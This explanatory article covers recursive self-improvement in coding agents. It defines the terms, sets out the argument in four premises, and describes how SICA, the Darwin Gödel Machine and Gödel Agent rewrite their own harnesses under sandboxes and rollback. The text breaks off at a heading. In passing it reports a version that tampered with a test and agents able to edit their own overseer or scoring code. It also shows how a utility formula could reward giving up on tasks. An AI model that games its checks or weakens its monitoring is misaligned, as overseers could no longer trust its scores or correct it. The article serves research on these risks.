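# Recursive self-improvement in coding agents: what an agent would need to improve itself, and why it is hard

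## The parts of a coding agent and the meanings of self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine that could surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, since that is one of those activities. It could then design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

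I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, offered no algorithm for any of this. The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it, along with the idea of a "seed AI" that starts the process.

Coding agents let researchers experiment with recursive self-improvement. A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. That program is itself code, so an agent that can fix other software can in principle edit the program it runs on. Since 2025, several research systems, including the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine, have edited their own code this way.

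### How a coding agent fixes a bug

Suppose a user reports that a calendar application rejects 29 February. A coding agent that fixes the bug has two parts. The *model* is the trained neural network that produces text. Its *weights*, the numbers set by training, determine how it responds to any input. The *harness* is the program around the model (many papers say "scaffold").

The harness first assembles a text containing standing instructions, a list of tools with the format for calling each one, and the bug report. The model then continues this text. It cannot open a file itself, so it writes a request, in the agreed format, to search the repository (the project's folder of code) for the function that reads dates. The harness recognises the request, runs the search, appends the result (perhaps three file names with line numbers) to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model.

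The cycle then repeats. The model outputs a request for one of the files, and the harness returns its contents. The model next outputs an edit to a faulty leap-year rule, followed by a command to run the project's tests. One test fails. The harness adds the error message to the model's input, and the model outputs a second edit. This time the tests pass, the model writes a closing message with no tool request, and the harness stops.

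The model's weights do not change during a session. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as stateless, meaning that it carries nothing over from one call to the next. Any information the agent has gathered about the date bug is therefore in the accumulated text or the edited files. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at each step. Developers measure this limit, the *context window*, in tokens, which are often a few characters long. A large repository does not fit in the window, so the harness has to select what to include. When the session ends, the harness typically discards the text.

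A harness does not have to work in this loop. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence (locate the fault, write a repair, validate it) and still achieves competitive results. The order of the steps is a design choice in the harness, so it is another thing that a person, or the agent, could change.

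Ren and colleagues write an agent as a pair. With θ for the weights and H for the harness (they use a different letter), the pair is

$$A = (\theta, H), \qquad H = (p, m, T, g),$$

where *p* stands for the prompts, *m* for memory, *T* for the tools, and *g* for the control logic, the code that settles what happens in what order. Behaviour comes from both members of the pair. Put the same model in a different harness and it may fix more bugs, or fewer.

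This makes scores on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, harder to interpret. The usual benchmark for coding agents is SWE-bench. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that each task supplies a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and that a solution has to fix the issue and pass the project's own tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such issues that people have checked. Anthropic describes the rise in SWE-bench scores, from low single digits to near the maximum in two years, as progress in models. But a model needs a harness to run a test suite, so each score also depends on the harness.

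### What the agent could change

An update to the pair can change only the harness, H, or only the model's weights, θ. Ren and colleagues describe harness changes as typically faster and easier to undo, and weight changes as slow and expensive but affecting everything the model does. A finer scale has five levels, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest.

*Notes and prompts* come first because they are plain text. SWE-Exp, a system in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, stores what it learns about repairs from one issue and retrieves it for later ones.

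*Tools and control flow* are program code, and a bad edit to them can stop the agent from running. Live-SWE-agent, another system in the same survey, writes new tools for itself while resolving an issue.

The *improver* is the part of a system that proposes and writes changes to the agent (some papers call it the "meta agent"). It can be a separate program. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner research agent and keeps the changes that hold up on benchmarks not used in the search. The outer agent is the improver, and an edit to the inner agent does not by itself change the outer one. The same paper describes MetaSkill-Evolve, which goes further by using a fast loop to evolve the skills for tasks and a slow loop to evolve a "meta-skill". Ren and colleagues reserve "meta-level" for skills that act on the agent's own configuration.

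*Training code*, the software that produces models, is harder still. An agent can edit it with the same tools it uses on other software, but the edits don't change any model until somebody runs the training. Anthropic gives each of its new models code that trains a small AI model and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached a speedup of about 52 times, but this did not change its own weights.

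The last level is the *weights*. Changing them takes training, which needs data, some signal of success and a lot of computing power, because an agent cannot usefully rewrite them line by line as it would a tool. SWE-RL, an example from the survey by Zhou and colleagues, updates a model's weights using feedback from coding tasks.

Zhou and colleagues, who use a coarser version of this ordering, warn that deeper changes are not always better. A deeper change influences more of the agent's decisions and is harder to trace or reverse, but a good note can help the agent more than a bad training run.

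### Three definitions and four test cases

*Self-modification* is any change an agent makes to its own harness or weights, whether or not the change helps. For example, a polymorphic virus modifies itself by rewriting its own code as it spreads. This example comes from *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises a classification Yampolskiy proposed in 2015.

*Self-improvement* is a self-modification that raises performance on tasks that were not used to choose it. Separate tasks are needed because some scores come out high by luck. If an agent tries twenty changes and keeps the one that scores best on ten bugs, it will probably show a gain on those bugs even if all twenty changes are worthless.

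*Recursive self-improvement* is self-improvement that also makes the agent better at producing the next improvement.

Suppose an agent fixes the date bug and then saves a note saying to check the leap-year rule first in this repository. The fix changed the calendar application but not the agent. The note is a self-modification if the harness loads it into later sessions. Zhou and colleagues do not count stored information that is never reused. The note is also a self-improvement if later repairs go better with it than without it. It could easily make them worse by leading the agent to check the leap-year rule when a bug has another cause.

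Next, the agent rewrites its edit tool to reject any edit that would leave a syntax error in a file. If the agent then resolves more issues it has not seen before, it has improved itself. This improvement is not yet recursive. A human programmer could have made the same change with the same result.

Now suppose the agent uses the new tool when it next works on its own harness, and this second rewrite is faster or better because of it. That is a minimal case of recursive self-improvement. To show it, an experimenter has to let the old and new agents each attempt the next improvement, from the same starting program and on the same budget. A higher benchmark score is not enough evidence, and neither is permission to edit the improver. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) points out that an editable improver is not necessarily a more effective one. The paper uses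 a separate word, *compounding*, for the stronger claim that the improver's gains themselves grow from round to round, which one faster rewrite cannot show.

Finally, engineers use a model to write code for its successor. On the definitions above, this is not even self-modification, because no agent has changed its own harness or weights. The successor is a different model, and people decided to train it. But if the "system" is the whole laboratory, including its staff, agents and computers, the process looks recursive, because each round's output increases the laboratory's capacity for the next. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes roughly this view in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, saying that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next.

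### Rival uses of the term

The laboratories disagree about the case of the engineers. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet." OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for any case where AI accelerates AI development, and on that basis reports "early signs" of it in today's systems. The two companies could therefore agree about how their engineers work and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also refers to "full RSI" as something the company does not yet know how to reach safely, but does not define the phrase.

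Researchers also use "self-improvement" to mean different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds the term applied to models that revise an answer before giving it, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that conduct AI research. In work on software agents, according to *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, "recursive self-improvement" now covers loops that improve the prompts, tools and memory around a *frozen model*, one whose weights stay fixed.

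Other papers define self-improvement much more broadly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes the whole process by which AI assists its own research and development, and treats the "self" as purely structural. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces the broad definition back to Good, whose idea concerned feedback in technological development and did not require one program to rewrite itself. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose replacing the goal of self-improvement with "co-improvement", in which human researchers and AI systems do AI research together.

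The label "recursive self-improvement" is weak evidence of what a paper's system does. Chen and colleagues read 114 studies in full, and 90 described their own systems this way. Only 26 studies claimed that the improvement procedure itself had become better, which is what "recursive" should add to "self-improvement".

Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" in "self-improvement" is. That is hard to answer for a laboratory, but a coding agent's self is clearly its weights and harness together, so we can check the case for recursion piece by piece.

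### The argument in four premises

Good got from a clever machine to a cleverer one in a single step, because he had defined his machine as better than people at everything, machine design included. A coding agent comes with no such guarantee. To reach a similar conclusion about it, the argument needs four premises:

1. The agent can read and change the program that runs it.
2. It can tell which changes are improvements.
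3. A version that is better at tasks is better at making the next improvement.
4. The gains do not run out while the model stays fixed, or the agent can improve the model too.

If all four conditions hold, each round produces an agent that is better able to carry out the next one, and the process can continue without a person supplying the improvements.

If the first premise is false, the agent can repair other people's software indefinitely without changing itself, so its developers would have to make every improvement to it.

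The second is necessary because most programs have far more ways to get worse than to get better. An agent that cannot tell harmful changes from useful ones will keep both, and the damaged version then writes the next change. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could modify its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues relay Jürgen Schmidhuber's assessment that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

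The recursion depends on the third premise. Benchmarks for coding agents mostly measure bug repair, but designing a better harness involves diagnosing why an agent fails across many tasks and guessing which change would help. If skill at repairing bugs does not carry over to designing harnesses, the agent may still improve for a while, but it will not get better at improving itself.

The fourth premise is needed because a harness can only draw on what its model can do. Yampolskiy classifies optimisation within a fixed framework as "weak" recursive self-improvement and holds that its returns inevitably diminish. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models an entire research system, which may still include people. Its equations include a similar effect called "frontier hardness", in which direct work on improvement becomes less productive as capability advances. A loop that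 satisfied the first three premises could therefore still slow to a stop after a few good rounds. An agent that could also improve its model would not face that particular limit, but it would have to succeed at the two hardest levels of change, the training code and the weights.

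## How an agent rewrites its own program

The first premise is that an agent can read and change its harness, the program that runs it. The harness is code, like a calendar application, but editing it is riskier because a bad edit can break the tool the agent would need for the repair. Much of the engineering in this area therefore aims to keep agents working after a bad edit.

Two systems from 2025 set the pattern. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) presented SICA in April, and *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presented the system of the same name in May.

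### One round of the loop

Both systems repeat the same steps, controlled by an outer program that the researchers wrote. This program keeps an archive of earlier versions of the agent and their scores, and begins each round by choosing one of them as the parent of the next version. In the first round, the archive contains only the version the researchers supplied.

The next step is to review the parent's failures in the records from its last benchmark run, which include its tool calls, the edits it submitted and the test results. Suppose they show that the agent rewrote an entire long file to change one line and left out a function. This is plausible because the first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could edit an existing file only by overwriting all of it.

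A model then proposes one change to the harness, such as adding a command that replaces a single passage in a file. Limiting each round to one change makes the result easier to interpret, because only one edit could have raised the score, though a higher score may also be due to luck. Zhang and colleagues also required that the change not be specific to any one repository, and they had the model write it up as an issue report, so the agent received the task in the same form as any other repair.

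The parent edits a copy of its own code, using the tools it uses on other software. The outer program then starts the copy as a separate process with its own memory. Some faults appear only at this point. For example, a person may not notice a misplaced field in a tool's description, but the service that hosts the model may reject the description, and the new agent then cannot call the tool. Zhang and colleagues included a warning about such misplaced fields in their prompts for one of their two benchmarks.

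If a copy starts, it is then evaluated. Benchmark runs are expensive, so the Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates candidates in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, each candidate first attempts ten tasks to show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts another fifty. Only a candidate that solves more than 40% of those sixty tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.

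The last step is to store or discard the candidate. SICA stored its failures too, since a record of a bad idea might keep a later version from trying it again. The Darwin Gödel Machine discarded any candidate that could no longer edit code. Zhou and colleagues distinguish between keeping an agent as a starting point for further search and adopting it for real work, because a version with a poor score may still contain code worth building on.

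### Why the agent edits a copy

Python normally loads a program's source code into memory when the program starts. If an agent edits one of its own tools and then calls it, the agent will usually run the old version from memory, so the call doesn't test the edit. The agent could restart to load the new files, but if they contain a serious error, no working agent will be left to fix it. Editing a copy avoids both problems because the agent can test the new code while the original still works.

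Robeyns and colleagues instruct SICA's overseer, a second model that monitors the agent as it works, to intervene at once if the agent is working on its own code and tries to test a new feature through its own running program. The overseer then tells the agent either to start a new agent from the edited folder or to write a test script.

The agent does not always manage to test its new version in full before the benchmark run. In a session of about ten minutes recorded by Robeyns and colleagues, the agent compared earlier versions in the archive and decided to build a tool for summarising the differences between files. It wrote the tool and debugged it until its own tests passed, then called a fresh helper to check the work. The helper tried to launch the whole new agent, but the command failed after two minutes. The helper then ran a short script that tested only the new tool, and this passed.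 The benchmark run was therefore the first full trial of the new version.

A copy protects the agent from its own edits, but researchers use separate safeguards for other risks. One is a *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which a program can reach only the files, network and computing power it is allowed to use. A sandbox limits damage outside the agent, such as a mistyped command that deletes the wrong folder or a runaway loop that ties up the machine, but it doesn't stop the agent from getting worse at its job.

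*Version control*, which programmers know from tools such as Git, keeps each version of a program with a record of what changed and which version it came from. Without that record, researchers who find a fault in the fortieth version cannot tell which edit introduced it or which other versions inherited it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive serves this purpose. Sakana AI co-developed the system, and in the company's summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the researchers credit this record of lineage with helping them catch a version that had tampered with a test.

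*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version, so that a bad change does not become permanent. The rollback command has to sit outside the agent, because a broken harness may be unable to run it. Restoring old code does not restore a file that the agent deleted elsewhere, which is one reason to have the sandbox as well. It also does not remove what later versions learned from the bad one. Zhou and colleagues describe a study, *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, of agents that store written procedures for later use. Defective procedures influenced later ones, so removing the originals still left faulty procedures in place.

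These safeguards matter more once an agent is doing real work between edits. Ouroboros, a system in the same survey, changes its own code in response to problems it encounters in ordinary work. After review, it uses the changed code for later work. Its developers benchmark frozen snapshots, so each score is evidence about only one version and does not show that the continuing process of updates is sound.

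### Changing a program while it runs

An agent can also rewrite itself in memory while it is running, without making a copy. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built one that does this in *Gödel Agent*. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Gödel Agent relies on a language model's judgement and a score instead of a proof.

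The agent rewrites itself by *monkey patching*, which means replacing a function or class inside a program that is already running. It can inspect its own code in memory, run its current method on a set of problems to get a score, write new code over the old, and continue to another round. If the main function used a loop to repeat these rounds, Python would keep running the old loop even after a patch replaced the function. Yin and colleagues therefore made the main function call itself at the end of each round, because each call looks up the function again and runs the latest version.

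Their notation shows how much of the program is open to change. Let π be the code that solves the tasks, *I* the improver, *r* the score and *g* the goal. With a fixed improver, each round computes

$$\pi_{t+1} = I(\pi_t, r_t).$$

In Gödel Agent the improver is one of the things that each round can rewrite:

$$\pi_{t+1},\, I_{t+1} = I_t(\pi_t, I_t, r_t, g).$$

Yin and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3.5, already an old model, on reading, science and mathematics questions. On MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages, it scored 64.2%, compared with 28.0% for prompting the model to reason step by step and 53.4% for an earlier system with a fixed improver. The freedom to rewrite anything sometimes helped. On a number puzzle called the Game of 24, the agent failed six times to improve the way it used the language model, then replaced that code with an ordinary search program,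 which solved every puzzle.

The same freedom also caused problems. Across 100 trials on MGSM, performance fell at some point in 92% and finished below its starting level in 14%. In 4%, the program stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had edited its own improvement code and could not continue. Error handling probably prevented more of these stops. When an operation fails, the program abandons the current sequence and passes the error message to the next step. Without error handling, accuracy on MGSM fell from 64.2% to 49.4%.

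According to the project page for *Gödel Agent*, changes take effect immediately, without a restart, and the process rolls back regressions. But 14% of trials ended worse than they began, which suggests that the rollback was unreliable. According to Yin and colleagues, the agent can revert to an earlier algorithm when performance declines, but the same program that made the bad edit decides whether to revert it.

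In a version without constraints, accuracy on MGSM rose to 90.6%, mainly because the agent had begun to call stronger models, such as GPT-4o, for help with some tasks. This was a change to the program, but the higher score is little evidence of how good the harness is.

These results may not fully apply to coding agents. Robeyns and colleagues object that Gödel Agent has special tools for altering small parts of itself and is not a general-purpose coding agent. A large harness has more interdependent parts, so patching them in memory could well go wrong more often.

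Live-SWE-agent, which Ren and colleagues place in the same line of work, changes itself less drastically while running, by writing new tools in the middle of a task. This is probably safer than patching the main function, because if a new tool fails, the agent sees an error message and still has its original command shell.

### SICA: always building on the best version

In ADAS, an earlier system for automated agent design, a separate, fixed agent made the improvements. Robeyns and colleagues removed this division in SICA, where the agent that solves benchmark problems also edits its own code. They hoped that as the agent got better at coding, it would also get better at editing itself.

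The algorithm is short. After version *i* has run on the benchmarks, the outer program finds the best version so far and has it write the next one:

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_{j \le i} U_j, \qquad A_{\hat{\imath}} \;\text{writes}\; A_{i+1},$$

where $U_j$ is the overall score of version *j*. The chosen version can consult the whole archive while it works. If a new version turns out badly, the next round goes back to the earlier winner, which amounts to automatic rollback.

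The first version of the agent could open, close and overwrite files, run shell commands, do arithmetic and extract statistics from the archive. It could also call *sub-agents*, which are further runs of the model with their own instructions and context. One was for writing code, one for general problem-solving and one for hard reasoning. A round of self-editing could take the main agent about an hour, long enough to fill its context window, so each sub-agent returned only a summary of its work.

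The overseer ran alongside the agents. Every 30 seconds by default, it received an outline of which agents were running and what they had done, and it judged whether any were stuck in a loop or had strayed from the task. It could send an agent a message or, if a warning had failed, cancel it. Robeyns and colleagues allowed the agent to modify the overseer as well as the tools and sub-agents, so an agent could in principle have weakened the component that monitored it.

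#### The score that picks the winner

SICA's choice of parent depends on a utility formula that rewards speed and thrift as well as correct answers. With *s* for the benchmark score (from 0 to 1), *c* for the cost in dollars and *t* for the time in seconds, the utility on a problem is

$$U = 0.5\,s + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{300}\right)\right).$$

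An agent that takes longer than 300 seconds is cut off, and its utility is halved.

An agent that gives up immediately and spends nothing gets zero for its answer and full marks for cost and time, so *U* = 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An agent that answers perfectly but spends $10 and finishes just inside 300 seconds gets the same utility, *U* = 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0.5. If the second agent runs slightly over time, its utility drops to 0.25, which is lower than that of the agent that gave up.

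Less extreme cases have the same problem. An attempt that succeeds with probability *q* has a higher expected utility than giving up only if

$$q > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{10}+\frac{t}{300}\right).$$

SICA's first version averaged $1.91 and 130 seconds per problem across all its benchmarks, which puts the threshold at about 31%. If those averages held for SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 17% of its tasks, it would have earned a higher utility by abandoning every task immediately. SICA did not adopt this strategy, and its SWE-bench score rose over the run. But the formula did not rule the strategy out, and a more thorough search might have found it.

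#### What the run produced

Robeyns and colleagues ran SICA for 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000. The agent ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its reasoning sub-agent used o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. They tested it on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competition-style programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and two benchmarks they made themselves for file editing and code navigation. The score rose from 17% to 53% on the SWE-bench tasks and from 65% to 71% on LiveCodeBench.

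The score on SWE-bench rose and fell between the first iteration and the last. It was 14% after one iteration and 38% after four, then fell to 27% by the eighth. It rose to 47% in the ninth, when the agent added a tool for finding where a program defines a given name. It was back at 27% in the thirteenth, reached 53% in the fourteenth and ended at 51%.

Some of these shifts in the score had little to do with the edits. The score rose from 22% to 38% in the fourth iteration, but the change listed for that iteration only simplified the tests for one of the agent's own tools. With so few tasks, the score can move a good deal by chance.

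The low starting point also makes the gain look larger. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the five-minute limit probably held the first version below what its model could do, especially on long SWE-bench tasks. Much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing, so the agent was partly learning to work within a time limit that doesn't apply to most SWE-bench scores.

They complained mainly that it was hard to get the model to propose changes that were new, feasible and interesting. A poor idea led to a long editing session and then an even more expensive benchmark run. Early suggestions also shaped later ones, so the agent tended to propose variations of the same idea. Of the 14 changes they list, at least nine concern editing files or displaying the differences between them, and three more concern the tool for finding names.

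### The Darwin Gödel Machine: keeping the also-rans

SICA's repetitiveness is a familiar problem in search. A program that always builds on the best version so far can get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even if a much better design is only a few changes away. Zhang and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine to avoid this.

Like Gödel Agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine does not require proof that a change will help. Zhang and colleagues argue that such proof is impossible in practice because a change's effect depends on the model's training and on the tasks. For example, a testing tool that suits one project may confuse the agent in another. The system therefore tests each change on a benchmark. "Darwin" refers to its archive, which keeps every version that can still edit code, even if it did not outperform its parent.

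The first agent was much simpler than SICA's. It had only a command shell and an editor that could show and replace whole files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the self-modifications.

#### Choosing a parent and a change

The outer program draws parents at random, with weights that favour high scores and neglected versions. For a version *i* with benchmark score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ children that can still edit code, the weight and the probability of selection are

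$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The first factor rises steeply with the score. It is 0.5 for a version that solves half its tasks and about 0.047 for one that solves a fifth, so if neither has children, the stronger version is roughly ten times as likely to be the parent. The second factor shrinks as a version accumulates children. Once the stronger version has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the weaker version, if it still has none, is almost as likely to be chosen. Every version without a perfect score keeps a nonzero chance of being the parent.

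A version's score only roughly predicts how good its descendants will be. Zhou and colleagues discuss a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that tries to estimate the descendants' value directly.

Zhang and colleagues used a separate model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, to decide what the parent should change about itself. They chose o1 because they found it reasoned better than the alternatives at the time. It received the agent's code, the log of a failed task, the agent's attempted fix and the test results, along with the benchmark's hidden tests, which the agent never saw during evaluation. The researchers recognised that giving o1 the hidden tests could lead to hard-coded answers, but they found none when they inspected the logs and changes by hand. The prompt also contained human advice, such as to keep tools general and avoid loops that might never end.

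The system Zhang and colleagues built relied on a different model and some human guidance for diagnosis, the step that was hardest for SICA. They see no fundamental reason why the agent could not do this itself.

#### Results and ablations

Over 80 iterations, each producing one candidate, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, with the agents using o3-mini during evaluation. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, so part of its apparent gain did not extend to the rest of the benchmark.

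The agent made sensible changes that a human engineer might also have made. It added the ability to view a file by line range and to replace a single passage. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents but led to better versions. An algorithm that built only on the current best version would probably have abandoned both.

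To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran *ablations*, versions of the experiment with one feature removed or replaced.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks | SWE-bench candidates still able to edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed improver (the first agent makes every edit) | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
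| No archive (each edit builds on the latest working version) | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Always the best parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |

Removing the archive did the most harm. Without it, the system gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. The failure came from edits that made the agent worse without breaking it, since every later edit had to build on the result. When an edit broke the agent completely, the system could return to the latest version that still worked.

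Always choosing the best version as the parent, which Zhang and colleagues intended as a replica of SICA's approach, gave 39.7%. This supports keeping weaker versions as possible parents, though a comparison between single runs is not strong evidence.

The system still reached 39.0% when the agent making the edits stayed fixed. About two thirds of the total gain, 19 points out of 30, therefore didn't require that agent to improve. The remaining 11 points might come from recursion.

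The comparison was also unequal in cost. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while runs with the fixed improver or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. Most of the money seems to have gone to testing new versions rather than writing them. The 60-task test cost about $350 per candidate. In the full system's run, 41 of the 80 candidates were sound enough to take it, for a total of roughly $14,000, compared with 26 candidates and roughly $9,000 in each of the cheaper runs. This difference in testing probably explains part of the gap.

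The scores of SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine are now out of date. They came mainly from a 2024 model, and according to Anthropic, SWE-bench scores have since climbed close to the maximum. A score of 50%, which in 2025 was comparable to that of the best open-source agent the benchmark's maintainers had checked, would now be far below the top scores.

#### Why half the candidates broke

A capable model made each edit deliberately, following a written plan, yet only 51.3% of the full system's candidates could still edit code. The rest had lost this basic ability, which both the benchmark and the next self-modification require.

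Part of the explanation is that a single error in the harness can disable the whole agent, whereas in most software a bug in one function spoils only one feature. Almost every action a coding agent takes passes through the same few pieces of code, which send text to the model, recognise its tool requests and apply its edits.

Editing a copy matters because a failed edit leaves the original agent intact. If an agent edited itself in place without a backup, and each edit had an independent 51.3% chance of leaving it functional, it would have less than a 4% chance of still working after five edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine could lose half its candidates and continue because each failure used up only one copy and a short test. Better models may well break themselves less often, but even if each edit had a 95% chance of leaving the agent functional, an agent without a backup would have only about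 a 36% chance of still working after twenty edits.

#### What stayed out of reach

Zhang and colleagues let the agent rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the model's weights. They left out rewriting the training code because of the computing power and complexity involved, but mention it as a future possibility. The agent also could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. It ran in a sandbox that isolated it from the host computer, restricted its network access and put a strict time limit on each run. Sakana AI adds that people supervised the process.

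It is less clear whether the agent may edit its scoring code. The main text defines self-improvement as changes to the agent's own code, but the ethics statement gives the permitted scope as that code "and evaluation harnesses". This matters because an agent that can edit its scoring code can raise its score without solving anything.

Within those limits, the first premise holds. Both systems edited the programs that ran them and produced working successors. SICA's agents could also edit their own overseer, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not change the search that selected which agents would produce new versions.

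## Reading and editing a codebase larger than the context window

The Darwin Gödel Machine could show a model its agent's code and the log of a failed task together. This isn't possible when the program is too large for the context window. An agent may have permission to edit every file of its harness but be unable to read, at once, all the code that an edit might break.

A line of code takes roughly ten tokens, so 100,000 lines take about a million, which is also about the size of the context window in the leading models of late 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 models, and 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of the window must be left for output. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives that model's input limit as 922,000 tokens, so a 100,000-line program would not quite fit, even without the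 harness's instructions and a bug report.

### What fits

Research harnesses are usually far smaller than this. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness, as about 100 lines long, or roughly 1,000 tokens. SWE-agent, which has hand-built tools for viewing and editing files, has close to 7,000 lines. That is about 70,000 tokens, which is less than a tenth of GPT-6.2 Astra's input limit.

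Commercial agents depend on much more code. Anthropic's Claude Code runs on Bun, a program that executes JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the version written in the Zig language has 535,496 lines, excluding comments. That is about 5.4 million tokens, nearly six times the input limit, not counting Claude Code itself. An agent could change its prompts or tools without reading any of Bun, but it might need to read a lot of it to find out why commands sometimes hang.

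A short training program can depend on a much larger codebase. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching program, defines and trains a small language model in about 600 lines, but those lines call PyTorch, a library of well over a million lines.

To diagnose its own failures, an agent also has to read the records of its benchmark runs. If a task takes 100 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens of requests, file contents and error messages, the record is 200,000 tokens long. A working candidate in the Darwin Gödel Machine attempted 60 tasks, so its records would total 12 million tokens at that length, about 170 times the size of SWE-agent's code. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided reading them all at once by diagnosing one failed task at a time. A single record fits in the context window, but the model cannot tell from it whether the same mistake caused many other tasks to fail.

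### What the model uses reliably

A model may overlook or misuse text that fits in its window. The simplest test hides a sentence in a long document and asks the model to retrieve it, and models do well when the question repeats the sentence's words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes that overlap. In one example, the hidden sentence says a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, about 3% of a million-token window. Debugging often requires the same kind of connection, because users who report a bug rarely know the names of the functions involved.

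*LongCodeBench*, by Rando, Romani and colleagues (2025), tested how well models answer questions about real repositories and repair bugs taken from GitHub, with inputs of up to a million tokens. The score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind most of SICA's and the Darwin Gödel Machine's results, fell from 29% to 3% as the input grew.

Long inputs can hurt a model's performance even when it can find all the information it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave five models mathematics, question-answering and coding tasks and padded the input. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, performance dropped by between 13.9% and 85%. It also dropped when the padding was blank space, which contains nothing to confuse with the answer. Having a model recite the relevant evidence before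 solving the problem helped somewhat.

These experiments all used old models, and newer ones probably do better at the same lengths, so the percentages are poor evidence about a model like Claude Fable 5.2. But they do show that a model can accept more text than it handles well. Price lists give only the window size, so a developer who wants to know how much text a model handles well has to measure it, preferably on the kind of code the agent will edit.

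### What rereading costs

The harness sends the whole accumulated text to the model again at every step. If each of *n* steps adds *d* tokens, the model processes *d* tokens at the first step, 2*d* at the second, and so on:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} kd = \frac{d\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

If an agent rereads its whole history at every step, a session of 100 steps that each add 2,000 tokens processes 10.1 million tokens in total, although the history is only 200,000 tokens long at the end. A session with twice as many steps processes about four times as many tokens.

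*Prompt caching* removes most of this cost. The provider stores the intermediate results that the model computes for each token and reuses them at the next step, as long as the new text begins with exactly the same tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of ordinary input, $10 for input that the provider stores for 30 minutes, and $0.40 for input it reads back from the cache. At these prices, caching would cut the input cost of the 100-step session from about $81 to about $6, made up of $2 to store 200,000 tokens once and just under $4 to read back 9.9 million tokens over the session.

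Caching makes rereading cheaper but frees no space in the context window. It is also unlikely to improve accuracy, since the model still works from the same long text. Long requests can also cost more per token. According to TrustList, input and cache tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra cost twice as much when a request has more than 272,000 input tokens.

### Finding the code that matters

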